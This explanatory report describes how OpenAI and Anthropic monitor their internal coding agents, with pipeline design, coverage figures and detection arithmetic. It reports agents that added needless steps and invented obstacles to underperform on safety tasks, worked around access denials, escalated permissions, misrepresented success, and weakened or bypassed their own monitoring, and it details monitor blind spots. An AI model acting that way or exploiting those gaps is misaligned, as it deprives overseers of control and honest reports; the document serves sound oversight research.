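# How frontier AI developers monitor their own coding and research agents for misalignment

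## What internal agents are and how a misalignment monitor works

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models and also use them in-house. An internal agent is an AI model that a developer runs inside its own company, with tools, to do coding, research or operations work. An employee gives it a task. The model then issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, sometimes for many steps before anyone looks at the result.

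These agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. Researchers call a model's behaviour misaligned when it departs from what its users or its developer intended. To catch such behaviour, some developers run a misalignment monitor alongside the agent. The monitor, usually a language model itself, reads the agent's records and flags what looks wrong. Most public information about these monitors comes from the companies that run them.

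### What the agents can reach

Internal agents mostly do ordinary engineering work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff used Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, for coding, data generation, research, model training, security and the safeguards on deployed products, in some settings without frequent human interaction. The model could use computing resources but had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic still concluded that the model had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions under review, and that its limited access alone could not rule out any of them.

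An agent tends to have roughly the same access as the employee who starts it. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which focused on the model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) noted that most technical employees, and agents with similar access, could collect substantial amounts of sensitive information without hitting a barrier. An agent that edits safeguard code could weaken the filters that keep outside users from getting dangerous help. One that edits training code or training data could change how the next model behaves. Unauthorised copies of a model could also run on the specialised chips in the computing clusters. Anthropic expected a substantial fraction of the catastrophic risk from Opus 4 to involve the company's internal use of the model, partly because models get powerful access there earliest and partly because sabotage there could do most to alter the later course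 of AI development.

Testing a model just before its public release therefore comes late, because the developer's staff may already be using it. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview before any customer did. Some models may never be released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. A safeguard that applies only at launch would not cover such a model.

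### Sabotage, reward hacking and exfiltration

Sabotage is deliberate damage by an AI agent to its developer's systems, research or decisions. For example, an agent running a safety experiment might quietly alter the data so that a dangerous model appears safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a post by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) introducing a longer document, uses sabotage as its broad category because, unlike hallucination (a model's invention of facts), sabotage at high capability levels poses new risks that a developer may struggle to address without preparation.

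Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting the grading instead of doing the work. In the standard programming example, a model has to write a function that passes a set of tests. It writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers but fails on all other inputs. Anthropic saw this behaviour in Opus 4 and excluded it from its definition of sabotage.

Exfiltration is the movement of data, code or model weights out of the systems where they belong. For example, an agent might copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a rented server outside the company. That copy could become a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, though a rogue deployment can also start on the developer's own chips. In the short run, Anthropic was more worried about leaks of sensitive information. Of the routes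 to harm it considered for Opus 4, it judged such leaks the least well defended and the most likely to produce a significant incident, though further from catastrophe than most of the others.

An agent can overstep its permissions without intending harm. A coding agent that works around a permission error, for example, may only be trying to finish its task. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview sometimes escalated its access when it was blocked during training. The company's threat model covers self-evidently undesirable actions whether or not the model intended the added risk, but excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Disregarding intent in this way seems right for a monitor, because deleting a safeguard has the same effect whatever the model intended.

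Overstepping can also become serious, and an agent that is only chasing a score can end up working against its monitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that were open to reward hacking. They then placed it in simulations where another language model faked every tool response. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack simulated outside systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

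The distinction still matters for interpreting a monitor's results. A saboteur has every reason to hide what it is doing, while an agent that oversteps has less reason to, and its records will often show plainly what it did. Catching many agents that overstep is therefore fairly weak evidence that a monitor would catch a saboteur.

### From recorded session to response

Companies build their monitors differently, but a generic pipeline has six steps.

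1. The software around the agent saves the trajectory, which is the full record of one session with its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. A session that leaves no record is invisible to every later step. Hence the importance of coverage, the share of internal agent activity that a monitor reads. The gaps can be mundane: in 2025 a small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of monitoring of their coding agents, for example because they handled private user data.

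2. A language model reads the trajectory. Its instructions describe the behaviour to look for, and it returns a verdict or a score. In one Anthropic test the monitor rated suspicion from 0 to 100, and researchers set the threshold to keep false positives, meaning harmless trajectories that the monitor flags, below 1%. Volume favours a cheap model at this step, or sampling. Anthropic's 2025 pilot ran its monitor on 10% of code edits and commands, although each reading also took in the earlier actions of the session.

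3. The monitor assigns a category, such as reward hacking or exfiltration, and a severity. An agent that switches off commit signing, a check on who wrote a piece of code, on one employee's laptop belongs near the bottom of the scale. An attempt to send model weights outside the company belongs at the top. Without this sorting, the urgent case waits in the same queue as the trivial one.

4. A second filter, typically a stronger model or one with more context, re-reads whatever the first reading flagged. The two stages need not use the same method. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts in 2026 for unauthorised internet activity, a first scan looked for simple signs such as public IP addresses and passed on 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude then read those, and the search found again the four incidents that the company already knew about.

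5. A person examines what is left. In the first week of Opus 4's internal use, an older Claude model read over 95% of about 15,000 coding trajectories and a researcher went through the 50 or so most suspicious. People get this step wrong too. In a related process, the vetting of training environments, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct automated flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

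6. The company responds. It might ask the employee what happened, undo a change or take away a permission. For Opus 4, Anthropic reckoned that a handful of unambiguous sabotage attempts could lead it to pull the model from key uses, modify it heavily or watch it far more closely.

Training a model until the monitor stops flagging it may teach the model to avoid flags while keeping the behaviour. A lack of flags would then no longer be evidence that the agent is behaving well. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it did not directly train models against the monitors it described. When it later added a real-time monitor to some of its training environments, it modified the design to avoid rewarding evasion.

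How much the first reading can catch also depends on whether the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering or acting, reflects what drives its actions.

### Offline and blocking monitors

That whole pipeline can review a trajectory after the agent has acted, which is called offline or asynchronous monitoring. A blocking monitor runs before an action and can stop it. Anthropic built one in the summer of 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. When this classifier detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

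How much harm an offline monitor can prevent depends on whether the harm can be undone. If an agent plants a bug in a research codebase and a reviewer finds it two days later, the team can remove the bug and rerun the experiments. Anthropic judged that most harms from targeted sabotage of safety research were recoverable if caught reasonably quickly, and that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough to avert catastrophe by that route. Documents leaked to the open internet can't be retrieved, though an alert can start an investigation and perhaps prevent the next leak. Only a check that runs before the agent's action takes effect can prevent the loss from exfiltration or from the deletion of anything without a backup.

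Blocking has its own weaknesses. The monitor must decide quickly, before the session ends, and every false positive interrupts legitimate work, which pushes the developer to set the threshold high. Some harm also has no single step to block. Anthropic's 2025 report considers a model that deliberately does safety research slightly badly, for example by running needlessly slow experiments and pursuing unpromising ideas. Each step would look like ordinary incompetence, and a reviewer is unlikely to see the pattern without reading many finished trajectories.

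Human approval is also a blocking check, but it is weaker than it sounds. In 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed unusual commands to its user before running them. Anthropic considered this review weak, and most users had set the tool to approve code changes and some code execution automatically. In the same report, Anthropic estimated that a classifier covering most internal use, with the power to intervene in rare cases, could cut the risks under discussion by more than a factor of ten. This estimate was a judgement with no measurement behind it, but it suggests how much risk Anthropic thought remained with after-the-fact review.

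### Why good monitors still produce mostly false alerts

Serious misbehaviour is rare, or at least developers hope so, and rarity does odd things to a monitor's output. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million trajectories, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful trajectories (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it raises 9 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. A second filter then keeps two thirds of the real alerts and one in 200 of the false ones.

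| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the first reading | 9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| After the second filter | 6 | about 50 | about 1 in 9 |

If *p* is the share of trajectories that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of alerts that are real is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is one in a million, this share depends mainly on *f*. For half of the first monitor's alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in a million harmless trajectories, a rate roughly a thousand times lower than the 0.1% assumed here.

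The second filter makes human review possible. At fifteen minutes per alert, reviewing every alert would take about 2,500 hours before this filter and about 14 hours after it. But the filter also discards 3 harmful trajectories, in addition to the 1 that the first reading missed, so the pipeline finds 6 of the 10. If the company records only 80% of its agents' sessions, and the harmful ones are spread evenly across them, the expected number found drops below 5.

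An empty review queue is also much stronger evidence against repeated misbehaviour than against a single well-chosen attempt. With an overall recall of 60%, the monitor misses a single harmful trajectory 40% of the time. It would miss all of ten harmful trajectories only about once in 10,000 times if the misses were independent. They probably are not, because a style of misbehaviour that the monitor misses once is likely to get past it again. Even so, the monitor is more likely to catch at least one of many attempts than to catch a single one. This is consistent with Anthropic's modest claim that its 2025 safeguards would probably detect a model that made a large number of suspicious attempts.

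The invented recall figure is also high for an early system. Anthropic's 2025 monitor had a recall of 50% on synthetic examples of subtle attacks, at a false positive rate of around 0.1%. The examples had to be synthetic because you can't tell from live traffic alone how many harmful trajectories the monitor missed.

### An early attempt: o1 in 2024

OpenAI published an early result of this kind with o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The first edition of the o1 system card, the safety document released with the model, describes what OpenAI (2024) called a rudimentary monitor. Researchers prompted GPT-4o, an earlier model, to look for deception in the reasoning and answers of o1-preview, the early version of o1. The monitor flagged 811 of 102,443 responses to synthetic chat prompts (0.79%). In nearly half of these (389), the reasoning suggested that the model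 knew its answer was made up, most often when a user asked for references that the model could not look up.

In the December edition, OpenAI (2024) reported a lower figure of 180 flags among the same number of responses, printed as 0.17% although the division gives 0.18%. In the largest group, 91 cases, the model withheld information to comply with a policy it had imagined. OpenAI found no case in which the model set out to deceive a user for any reason other than satisfying the request. The drop from 0.79% to 0.18% may not show progress between models, because the December text attributes the flagged answers to o1 but describes the responses as o1-preview's.

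In both editions, OpenAI reported that the monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal set of deceptive and honest examples. Accuracy combines missed deceptions and false alarms, so this figure gives neither the recall nor the false positive rate, and both are needed to calculate how well a monitor works when deception is rare. The test also differed greatly from monitoring an agent at work, because OpenAI wrote the prompts specifically for it and the monitor read chat answers rather than records of commands run on company systems.

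## OpenAI's live monitoring of its internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published results from a monitor it had run for five months on its staff's real work with coding agents. The 2024 test of o1 had covered only chat answers to synthetic prompts. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* called the monitoring one of the first large-scale efforts to observe agents in live use. The monitor read each session only after it had ended, so the article's description of the system as real-time overstates its speed.

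### What the monitor reads and who sees the alerts

OpenAI built the monitor on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor has access to the full conversation in standard internal deployments: user, developer and assistant messages, chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. It checks for behaviour that seems inconsistent with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules.

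The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and assigns a category and a severity level. OpenAI reserves the highest level for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while deceiving people. Members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, look into the cases the system escalates.

The system is therefore an offline monitor, which reviews agents' actions too late to prevent irreversible harm. OpenAI acknowledged that a shorter delay would make the system more valuable for security and could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

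Any system that reads everything employees' agents do raises a problem of staff privacy. To address this, OpenAI has a model read everything and shows people only the interactions that look problematic. This is a sensible compromise, but if nobody opens the unflagged sessions, nobody learns what the monitor missed in them. Random audits would help with common failures but hardly at all with rare ones. If one session in a million is harmful, a reviewer who opens 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one.

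### Tens of millions of trajectories, about 1,000 alerts

Over the five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from red-teaming, in which staff stage or provoke bad behaviour to test the safeguards. Less than 0.1% of traffic was not monitored, mainly in custom or local setups.

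"Tens of millions" could mean anything from 20 million to 90 million. IT Brief UK's account doesn't make clear whether a conversation and a trajectory are the same unit. If they are, between one in 20,000 and one in 90,000 produced a moderate alert. The 1,000 alerts work out at about seven a day, few enough for people to look at each one properly. Even if all of them had been false alarms, the false positive rate at this level would be at most 0.005%, a twentieth of the rate in the worked example above. A monitor can achieve such a low rate either by distinguishing good behaviour from bad very well or by rarely flagging anything, and the number of alerts isn't enough to determine which is the case here.

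The count of 1,000 moderate alerts includes some staged misbehaviour and excludes anything the monitor rated below moderate, so it doesn't measure how often OpenAI's agents misbehaved. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the research organisation Transluce. Around 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and around 2% contained a severe case of evading oversight. Each rate is at least 400 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts.

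Most of that gap may come from definitions. Zhang's severe cases include agents that merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed a reviewer's approval, and a company whose top severity level is meant for scheming might rate such cases low. The agents and users also differed. The comparison therefore gives no estimate for OpenAI, but it suggests that ordinary dishonesty about finished work is much more common than a count of escalated alerts would indicate.

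The 0.1% of traffic that is not covered would still be 20,000 trajectories out of 20 million, if the percentage applies to trajectories. These sessions are also not a random sample, because an employee who needs a custom setup is probably doing unusual work, possibly with unusual access.

### Agents that worked around restrictions

OpenAI found that its models could be too willing to work around restrictions to achieve the user's goal, particularly when the wording of the request encouraged this. Marcus Williams, the OpenAI researcher who announced the results on an AI safety forum, described the main type of misalignment as an obsession with "completing the task", or with seeming to do so. OpenAI had detected no real case of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

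In one case reported by IT Brief UK, an agent that had been denied access to a system tried several times to get around the refusal, and tried to make those attempts less conspicuous, before switching to an approach that complied with the rules. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to the wording of its developer prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. After OpenAI revised the prompt, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

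This episode is probably the best evidence that the monitoring was useful, because it led OpenAI to a cause that the company could change. The improvement is also easier to trust than one from training a model against its monitor, since new wording doesn't reward the model for hiding misbehavior. It is harder to say how much of the drop came from the new wording. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a later overview of its methods, warns that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models, and such changes also complicate comparisons between months. Incidents continued after the prompt stopped encouraging the behavior, so bad wording can't be the whole explanation.

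### From "none detected" to "none present"

Live traffic has an advantage over tests because its tasks and consequences are real. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI later found, somewhat to its surprise, that models that often try to work out what an evaluation is measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so tests alone would have made those models look worse than they were.

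Monitors can read nearly all the traffic and still fail to recognise what is in it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators test three claims separately: that monitors run in every internal setting, that they would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The 0.1% figure is relevant only to the first claim. The absence of top-level alerts is some evidence for the second, but how strong it is depends on a number that OpenAI did not have.

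If scheming trajectories occur at random, with *N* expected in five months, and the monitor independently gives each one a top-level alert with probability *r* (its recall), the chance of seeing no such alert is *e*^(−*rN*). This chance falls below 5% once *rN* exceeds about 3, so zero alerts would rule out only values of *N* above about 3/*r* at 95% confidence. *N* could still be as high as about 6 if recall were 50%, 30 if it were 10%, and 300 if it were 1%.

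This formula does not depend on the amount of traffic. Tens of millions of clean readings make the *rate* of scheming look tiny, but they do not tighten the limit on the number of cases, and a single successful case might do serious damage. The value of *r* was also unknown. OpenAI said it could not yet measure with confidence how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic, and the monitor's perfect score on a sabotage test came from a task easier than live monitoring.

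OpenAI did offer one check on recall. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found others that might have gone unnoticed. If the employee reports are treated as a sample of all the cases the monitor should catch, its estimated recall is 100%.

But the method only works if employees and the monitor catch problems independently, and they don't. Employees notice when an agent ignores an instruction or deletes the wrong file, and a model reading the record will probably flag the same thing. Both are likely to miss well-hidden damage. IT Brief UK also doesn't say how many reports there were. Ten matches out of ten would still be compatible with a recall as low as about 74%, and thirty out of thirty with about 90%, even for conspicuous cases alone. The check does show that the monitor works better than waiting for employees to complain.

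When a forum reader asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it, Williams replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack. He said the models seemed very easy to monitor and unable to control what they wrote in their chain of thought, so in the near term he expected the monitors to catch a model while it was planning an attack. He added that red-teaming the monitor was now a high priority.

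This is a good argument for giving the March result some weight. An agent that has to reason in a visible chain of thought can't easily hide a plan, so zero top-level alerts is decent evidence that the models of early 2026 didn't scheme often. But the argument depends on those models having limited control over what their chain of thought reveals. By October, OpenAI said that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, had gained more of this control, according to *OpenAI*, Diario TI's Spanish-language report on the expanded system.

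*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report in which researchers noticed Astra adding needless prerequisites to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI then built a coding evaluation with tasks that were matched except for being framed as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing.

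GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did not show this pattern, so the finding is no reason to think that agents were quietly underperforming in March. But it does show that OpenAI's monitors could miss the problem when reading such sessions. Unlike in March, staff noticed something that the monitors had not flagged.

### Were the motives only about the task?

In March OpenAI reported no evidence of motivations beyond the original task, such as self-preservation or scheming. Some forum readers thought that the company's own examples contradicted this. In one example, an automated process had sent a model the same trivial question hundreds of times. The model began to answer with prompt injections, which are instructions written to hijack whatever system reads them, some of them destructive. To some readers, the model seemed to be trying to make the questions stop, which would be a motivation beyond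 the task of answering them.

Williams agreed that the behaviour was worth investigating but doubted this reading, because the injected instructions were unlikely to have stopped the loop. He thought it more likely that the model was repeating material from its training against prompt injection. He also mentioned another case, in which an agent seemed to be trying to inject itself with instructions that could more plausibly have ended a repetitive process.

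Williams softened the general claim, writing that the core point was that the goals seemed myopic and that OpenAI could perhaps have phrased it better. A myopic goal does not extend past the current session. This is a weaker claim than "only the task", because a model could want a tedious exchange to end, or want to look successful, without caring about anything that happens afterwards. It is still reassuring in one respect, because a myopic agent has no reason to plant a flaw that would benefit it only months later. Such an agent may still have strong reasons to disable a safeguard that blocks it today, and wanting to seem finished is a motive for deceiving the user.

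Later evidence made the "only the task" reading less plausible. In October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reported, OpenAI disclosed that two agents on routine coding tasks had weakened the monitoring around them after considering whether to preserve it. The company said it had no satisfying explanation. Williams's account of Astra's underperformance, as quoted by thezvi, also suggests a motive other than completing the task. He saw no evidence of strategy, and suggested that the model finds some safety tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse them openly. Holding back effort because it dislikes the work would still be far milder than scheming.

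According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI wants to find out whether its models merely fail to understand why monitoring matters or have "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". It plans to run paired evaluations, restart agents many times from the same point to see how they continue, and probe the models' internal activations. A monitor cannot settle the question because it records what a model writes and does, and the motive has to be inferred from that. A useful paired evaluation might give an agent the same job twice, once with a monitor in the way and once with equally inconvenient ordinary software. If agents remove the monitor more often than the other software, carelessness can't explain the difference.

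### Coverage and speed after March

Later estimates of coverage were lower than the March figure. In the summer of 2026, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring from the inside. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that 99.2% of traffic from OpenAI's internal Codex coding agents was eligible for monitoring. However, the monitor missed about 10% of this eligible traffic from May to July, so it read roughly 89% of the total. OpenAI's staff had noticed the gap before the review began and fixed it during the review.

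For a wider set of agents, CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that between 75% and 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible. By the end of October, OpenAI reported full coverage of internal Codex use.

| Traffic | Period | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agents | Five months to March 2026 | Over 99.9% covered | IT Brief UK |
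| Internal Codex agents | Summer 2026 | 99.2% eligible | Constantin |
| Eligible Codex traffic | May to July 2026 | About 90% read | Constantin |
| All internal agents on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 | Summer 2026 | 75–94% eligible | CNA |
| Internal Codex agents | October 2026 | All covered | Diario TI |

The March figure may still be right, since the later estimates cover other months and the broadest one includes agents that do no coding. But "eligible" describes what a monitor is supposed to read, so a fault can leave a 10% gap in monitoring without changing that figure. A percentage for coding agents also excludes anything those agents launch. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI saw several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The company now plans to require a safety case, a structured argument that the monitoring is adequate,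 for every category of workload, and to shut down workloads that fall short.

The system that OpenAI described on 29 October also reads traffic differently. Diario TI sets out four layers:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, take the first pass. OpenAI tuned them to flag generously, and it also sends on a random 5% of the traffic that they do not flag.
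2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's full history and run code in a sandbox.
4. For sensitive workloads, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

The random 5% helps estimate the missing recall figure. If the second layer finds three real cases in that sample, the probes have probably missed about 60 in all. This measures only the probes' recall, though, and doesn't count misbehaviour that the language model can't recognise. The layers also change what "covered" means. If they apply to Codex traffic as they do elsewhere, by October probes checked all of it and a language model checked only part, whereas in March GPT-5.4 Thinking had access to whole sessions.

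Alerts became faster, at least in training. The most urgent ones now usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September case in which a person began reviewing an alert three minutes after it arrived. Because of false alarms, OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for frontier training runs. Alerts from most other traffic wait for working hours, and OpenAI had switched off paging for internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

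OpenAI partly makes up for this with Auto-Review, which can stop an action before it happens and is required for all internal Codex use. The company is also working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Diario TI points out that the October account contained no numerical detection rates. Without a published recall rate, meaning the share of misbehavior that the monitoring catches, a month with few alerts could mean either that agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitoring missed it.

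## Anthropic's live monitoring of internal Claude use

Anthropic has described its monitoring mainly in its risk assessments, which estimate how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. They give fewer alert counts than OpenAI published in March 2026, but they explain in more detail how much safety Anthropic thinks monitoring provides. In about a year, the monitoring system grew from a pilot on one coding tool to a pipeline covering most of Anthropic's internal agents.

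### From one coding tool to most internal agents

In the summer of 2025, the monitor covered only sessions with Claude Code, the tool staff most often used to let Claude act directly on company systems. Anthropic usually ran the monitor on the same model as the agent, after checking that this caught synthetic attacks about as well as using a weaker model. The monitor sampled the work of more than 90% of employees and flagged about ten actions a week out of roughly 50,000. A specialist in AI control (the study of using models safely even if they may be working against their developer) reviewed the flagged actions.

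The monitor checked only one in ten edits and commands. If the sampling was random, a session with 30 edits and commands had about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of being checked at least once.

Anthropic also relied heavily on its employees, who tend to be careful with a new model and quick to report odd behaviour. It expected their ordinary use to be one of the main ways it would detect attempted sabotage. In a second pilot, a Claude model read proposed changes to the shared codebase and compared each change's stated purpose with its actual effect.

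These assessments became routine in February 2026. Anthropic had committed to assessing the sabotage risk of every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and its *Sabotage Risk Report* did this for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then covered every model the company ran, including those it used only internally, and the company expected to publish a new edition every three to six months. Both documents listed internal monitoring as a main safeguard, and in both the automated offline monitor was still for Claude Code. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on unredacted text, which gave these outside reviewers more detail than the public had.

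By April 2026, when Mythos Preview was in wide internal use, Anthropic had two monitors, both running on Opus 4.6, that together covered most agent use inside the company. The August 2026 Risk Report described a similar design. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor had moved to the newer Opus 4.8, and Anthropic read some kinds of traffic in full but only small samples of others.

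Anthropic announced its largest extension of monitoring on 31 August, after Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It said it had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The company said its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

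In its pilot report ten months earlier, Anthropic had listed much of this as a possible improvement. It proposed automatic monitoring across most internal uses, and ready-made monitors that staff could attach to experimental agents with trivial code changes. Anthropic thought the ready-made monitors alone could cut the risks under discussion by as much as half. Given that estimate, ten months was slow, although internal use was growing and changing throughout.

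| Period | Models used as monitors | Coverage | Human review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Usually the agent's own model | Most Claude Code users, by sampling | About 10 actions a week | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 for both | Most internal agent use | About 50 trajectories a week | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | About half of agent text read by the fuller monitor | About 50 trajectories a week | rud.is |

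Human review did not grow between April and August. Fifty trajectories a week is about seven a day, close to OpenAI's rate of roughly seven moderate alerts a day. Both companies seem to have settled on a number that a few specialists can read properly. If the number of reviews stays fixed as traffic grows, automatic filters have to screen out more cases, so the quality of the system depends increasingly on whether they rank the right 50 highest.

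### Two monitors and a filter

The completion-only monitor reads only what the agent produced at a given step, including its chain of thought. The prompt-and-completion monitor also reads the user's request, the files the agent opened and the output of earlier commands. Late in a long task, this extra input can include a great deal of code and command output, so leaving it out presumably makes the completion-only monitor much cheaper to run.

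The missing context matters more for some behaviours than others. If an agent writes that it will delete the old training files, a reader who can't see the request can't tell whether the user asked for this or the agent is sabotaging the work. The request hardly matters if the agent writes that it should hide a change from the reviewer. In the April design, everything the completion-only monitor flagged also went to the fuller monitor, which could check whether the user had asked for the action.

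The first version of Anthropic's fuller monitor answered immediately, while a later version wrote out its reasoning first. The later version flagged 1% of internal traffic, up from 0.3%, and had a higher detection rate on most of Anthropic's tests. The completion-only monitor flagged 1.2% of internal traffic.

Each monitor has its own second-stage filter. The filter for the fuller monitor discards about 95% of flags, and a tool summarises the rest in several layers, producing about 30 transcript summaries a week for a researcher. Cases from the other monitor bring the total to roughly 50 trajectories, and researchers escalate any that need more investigation.

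Those percentages suggest that the summarising step also discards many flags. The fuller monitor flags 1% of traffic, and one in twenty of those flags survives, which leaves one item in 2,000. Thirty summaries a week could therefore include every surviving flag only if the monitor read no more than about 60,000 items a week. The 2025 pilot already covered around 50,000 actions a week from one tool, and by April Anthropic was using a more capable model more widely and with more autonomy. Most of the surviving flags therefore probably never reached a person as separate cases.

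The later stages therefore matter as much as the monitors, but Anthropic knew less about those stages. It regularly updated the second-stage filters without measuring how each change affected recall.

Choosing the monitor's model also involves a trade-off. In 2025 the monitor was usually as capable as the agent, which helps it follow the agent's actions but raises the possibility of collusion, in which a model overlooks misconduct by a copy of itself. By April an older model was monitoring Mythos Preview, although the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gap between earlier releases. An older model from the same company may still share some of the newer one's tendencies, and is more likely to misunderstand what the newer one has done.

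Anthropic thought collusion unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the related systems that score and monitor models in training. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by methods that did not depend on a model's score, such as random sampling. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering with scores. They also ran small tests in which a model acting as monitor might be tempted to overlook another copy's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning, though Anthropic described these scenarios as probably not very realistic.

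### What the monitors look for

Anthropic designed the second stage to emphasise actions that could lead to the worst outcomes. In April 2026 it organised these into six pathways:

- an agent does safety research slightly badly across the board;
- an agent undermines a particular piece of safety research;
- an agent plants a back door in code for a later misaligned model to use;
- an agent poisons the training data of future models;
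- an agent copies its own weights out of the company and operates independently;
- an agent sets up a lasting rogue deployment inside the company.

The February and August assessments also included two pathways through other organisations: sabotaging research at other AI developers and manipulating decisions in major governments. A monitor on Anthropic's internal traffic can do little about either. Anthropic judged that the monitors would catch most kinds of misbehaviour by a coding agent, but made an exception for deliberate underperformance. Monitoring therefore provides much less protection on the first pathway than on the others.

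The monitors also detect more ordinary misconduct. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, lists the results by category.

| Behaviour found by offline monitoring | Share of completions |
|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | Under 0.01% |
| Escalating the permissions of a subagent (a helper agent) | Under 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Under 0.0002% |

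The monitoring found no sandbagging, openly malicious action or long-running strategic deception. The four categories together account for at most about 0.02% of completions, while the fuller monitor flagged between 0.3% and 1% of what it checked. If both figures refer to the same traffic, no more than about one flag in fifteen fell into any of the four categories, which would explain why the second stage discards so many flags.

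The reported dishonesty rate, 0.0002% of completions, looks suspiciously low. Zhang found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of real coding sessions. The two rates are not directly comparable because a completion is a single step of a session, but even at 500 completions per session, Anthropic's rate would amount to at most 0.1% of sessions, a twentieth of Zhang's rate. Mythos Preview may have been more honest than the agents in Zhang's data. It seems at least as likely that Anthropic counted only blatant cases, or that its monitors missed many cases where an agent overstated what it had done.

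### What turned up in internal use

In the 2025 pilot, the monitors caught nothing that would have significantly weakened Anthropic's security or counted as a meaningful first step towards a rogue deployment. They caught some, but not all, of the known cases in which Claude did something the user clearly had not intended. All the known cases were harmless. Anthropic's security tools, set up mainly to catch human intruders, also detected no incidents related to misalignment.

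Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was moderately more over-eager than earlier models when operating a computer through its graphical interface, but otherwise did not reward hack significantly more often. Anthropic included this finding in its assessment of the model's training and did not credit it to the monitors on employees' sessions.

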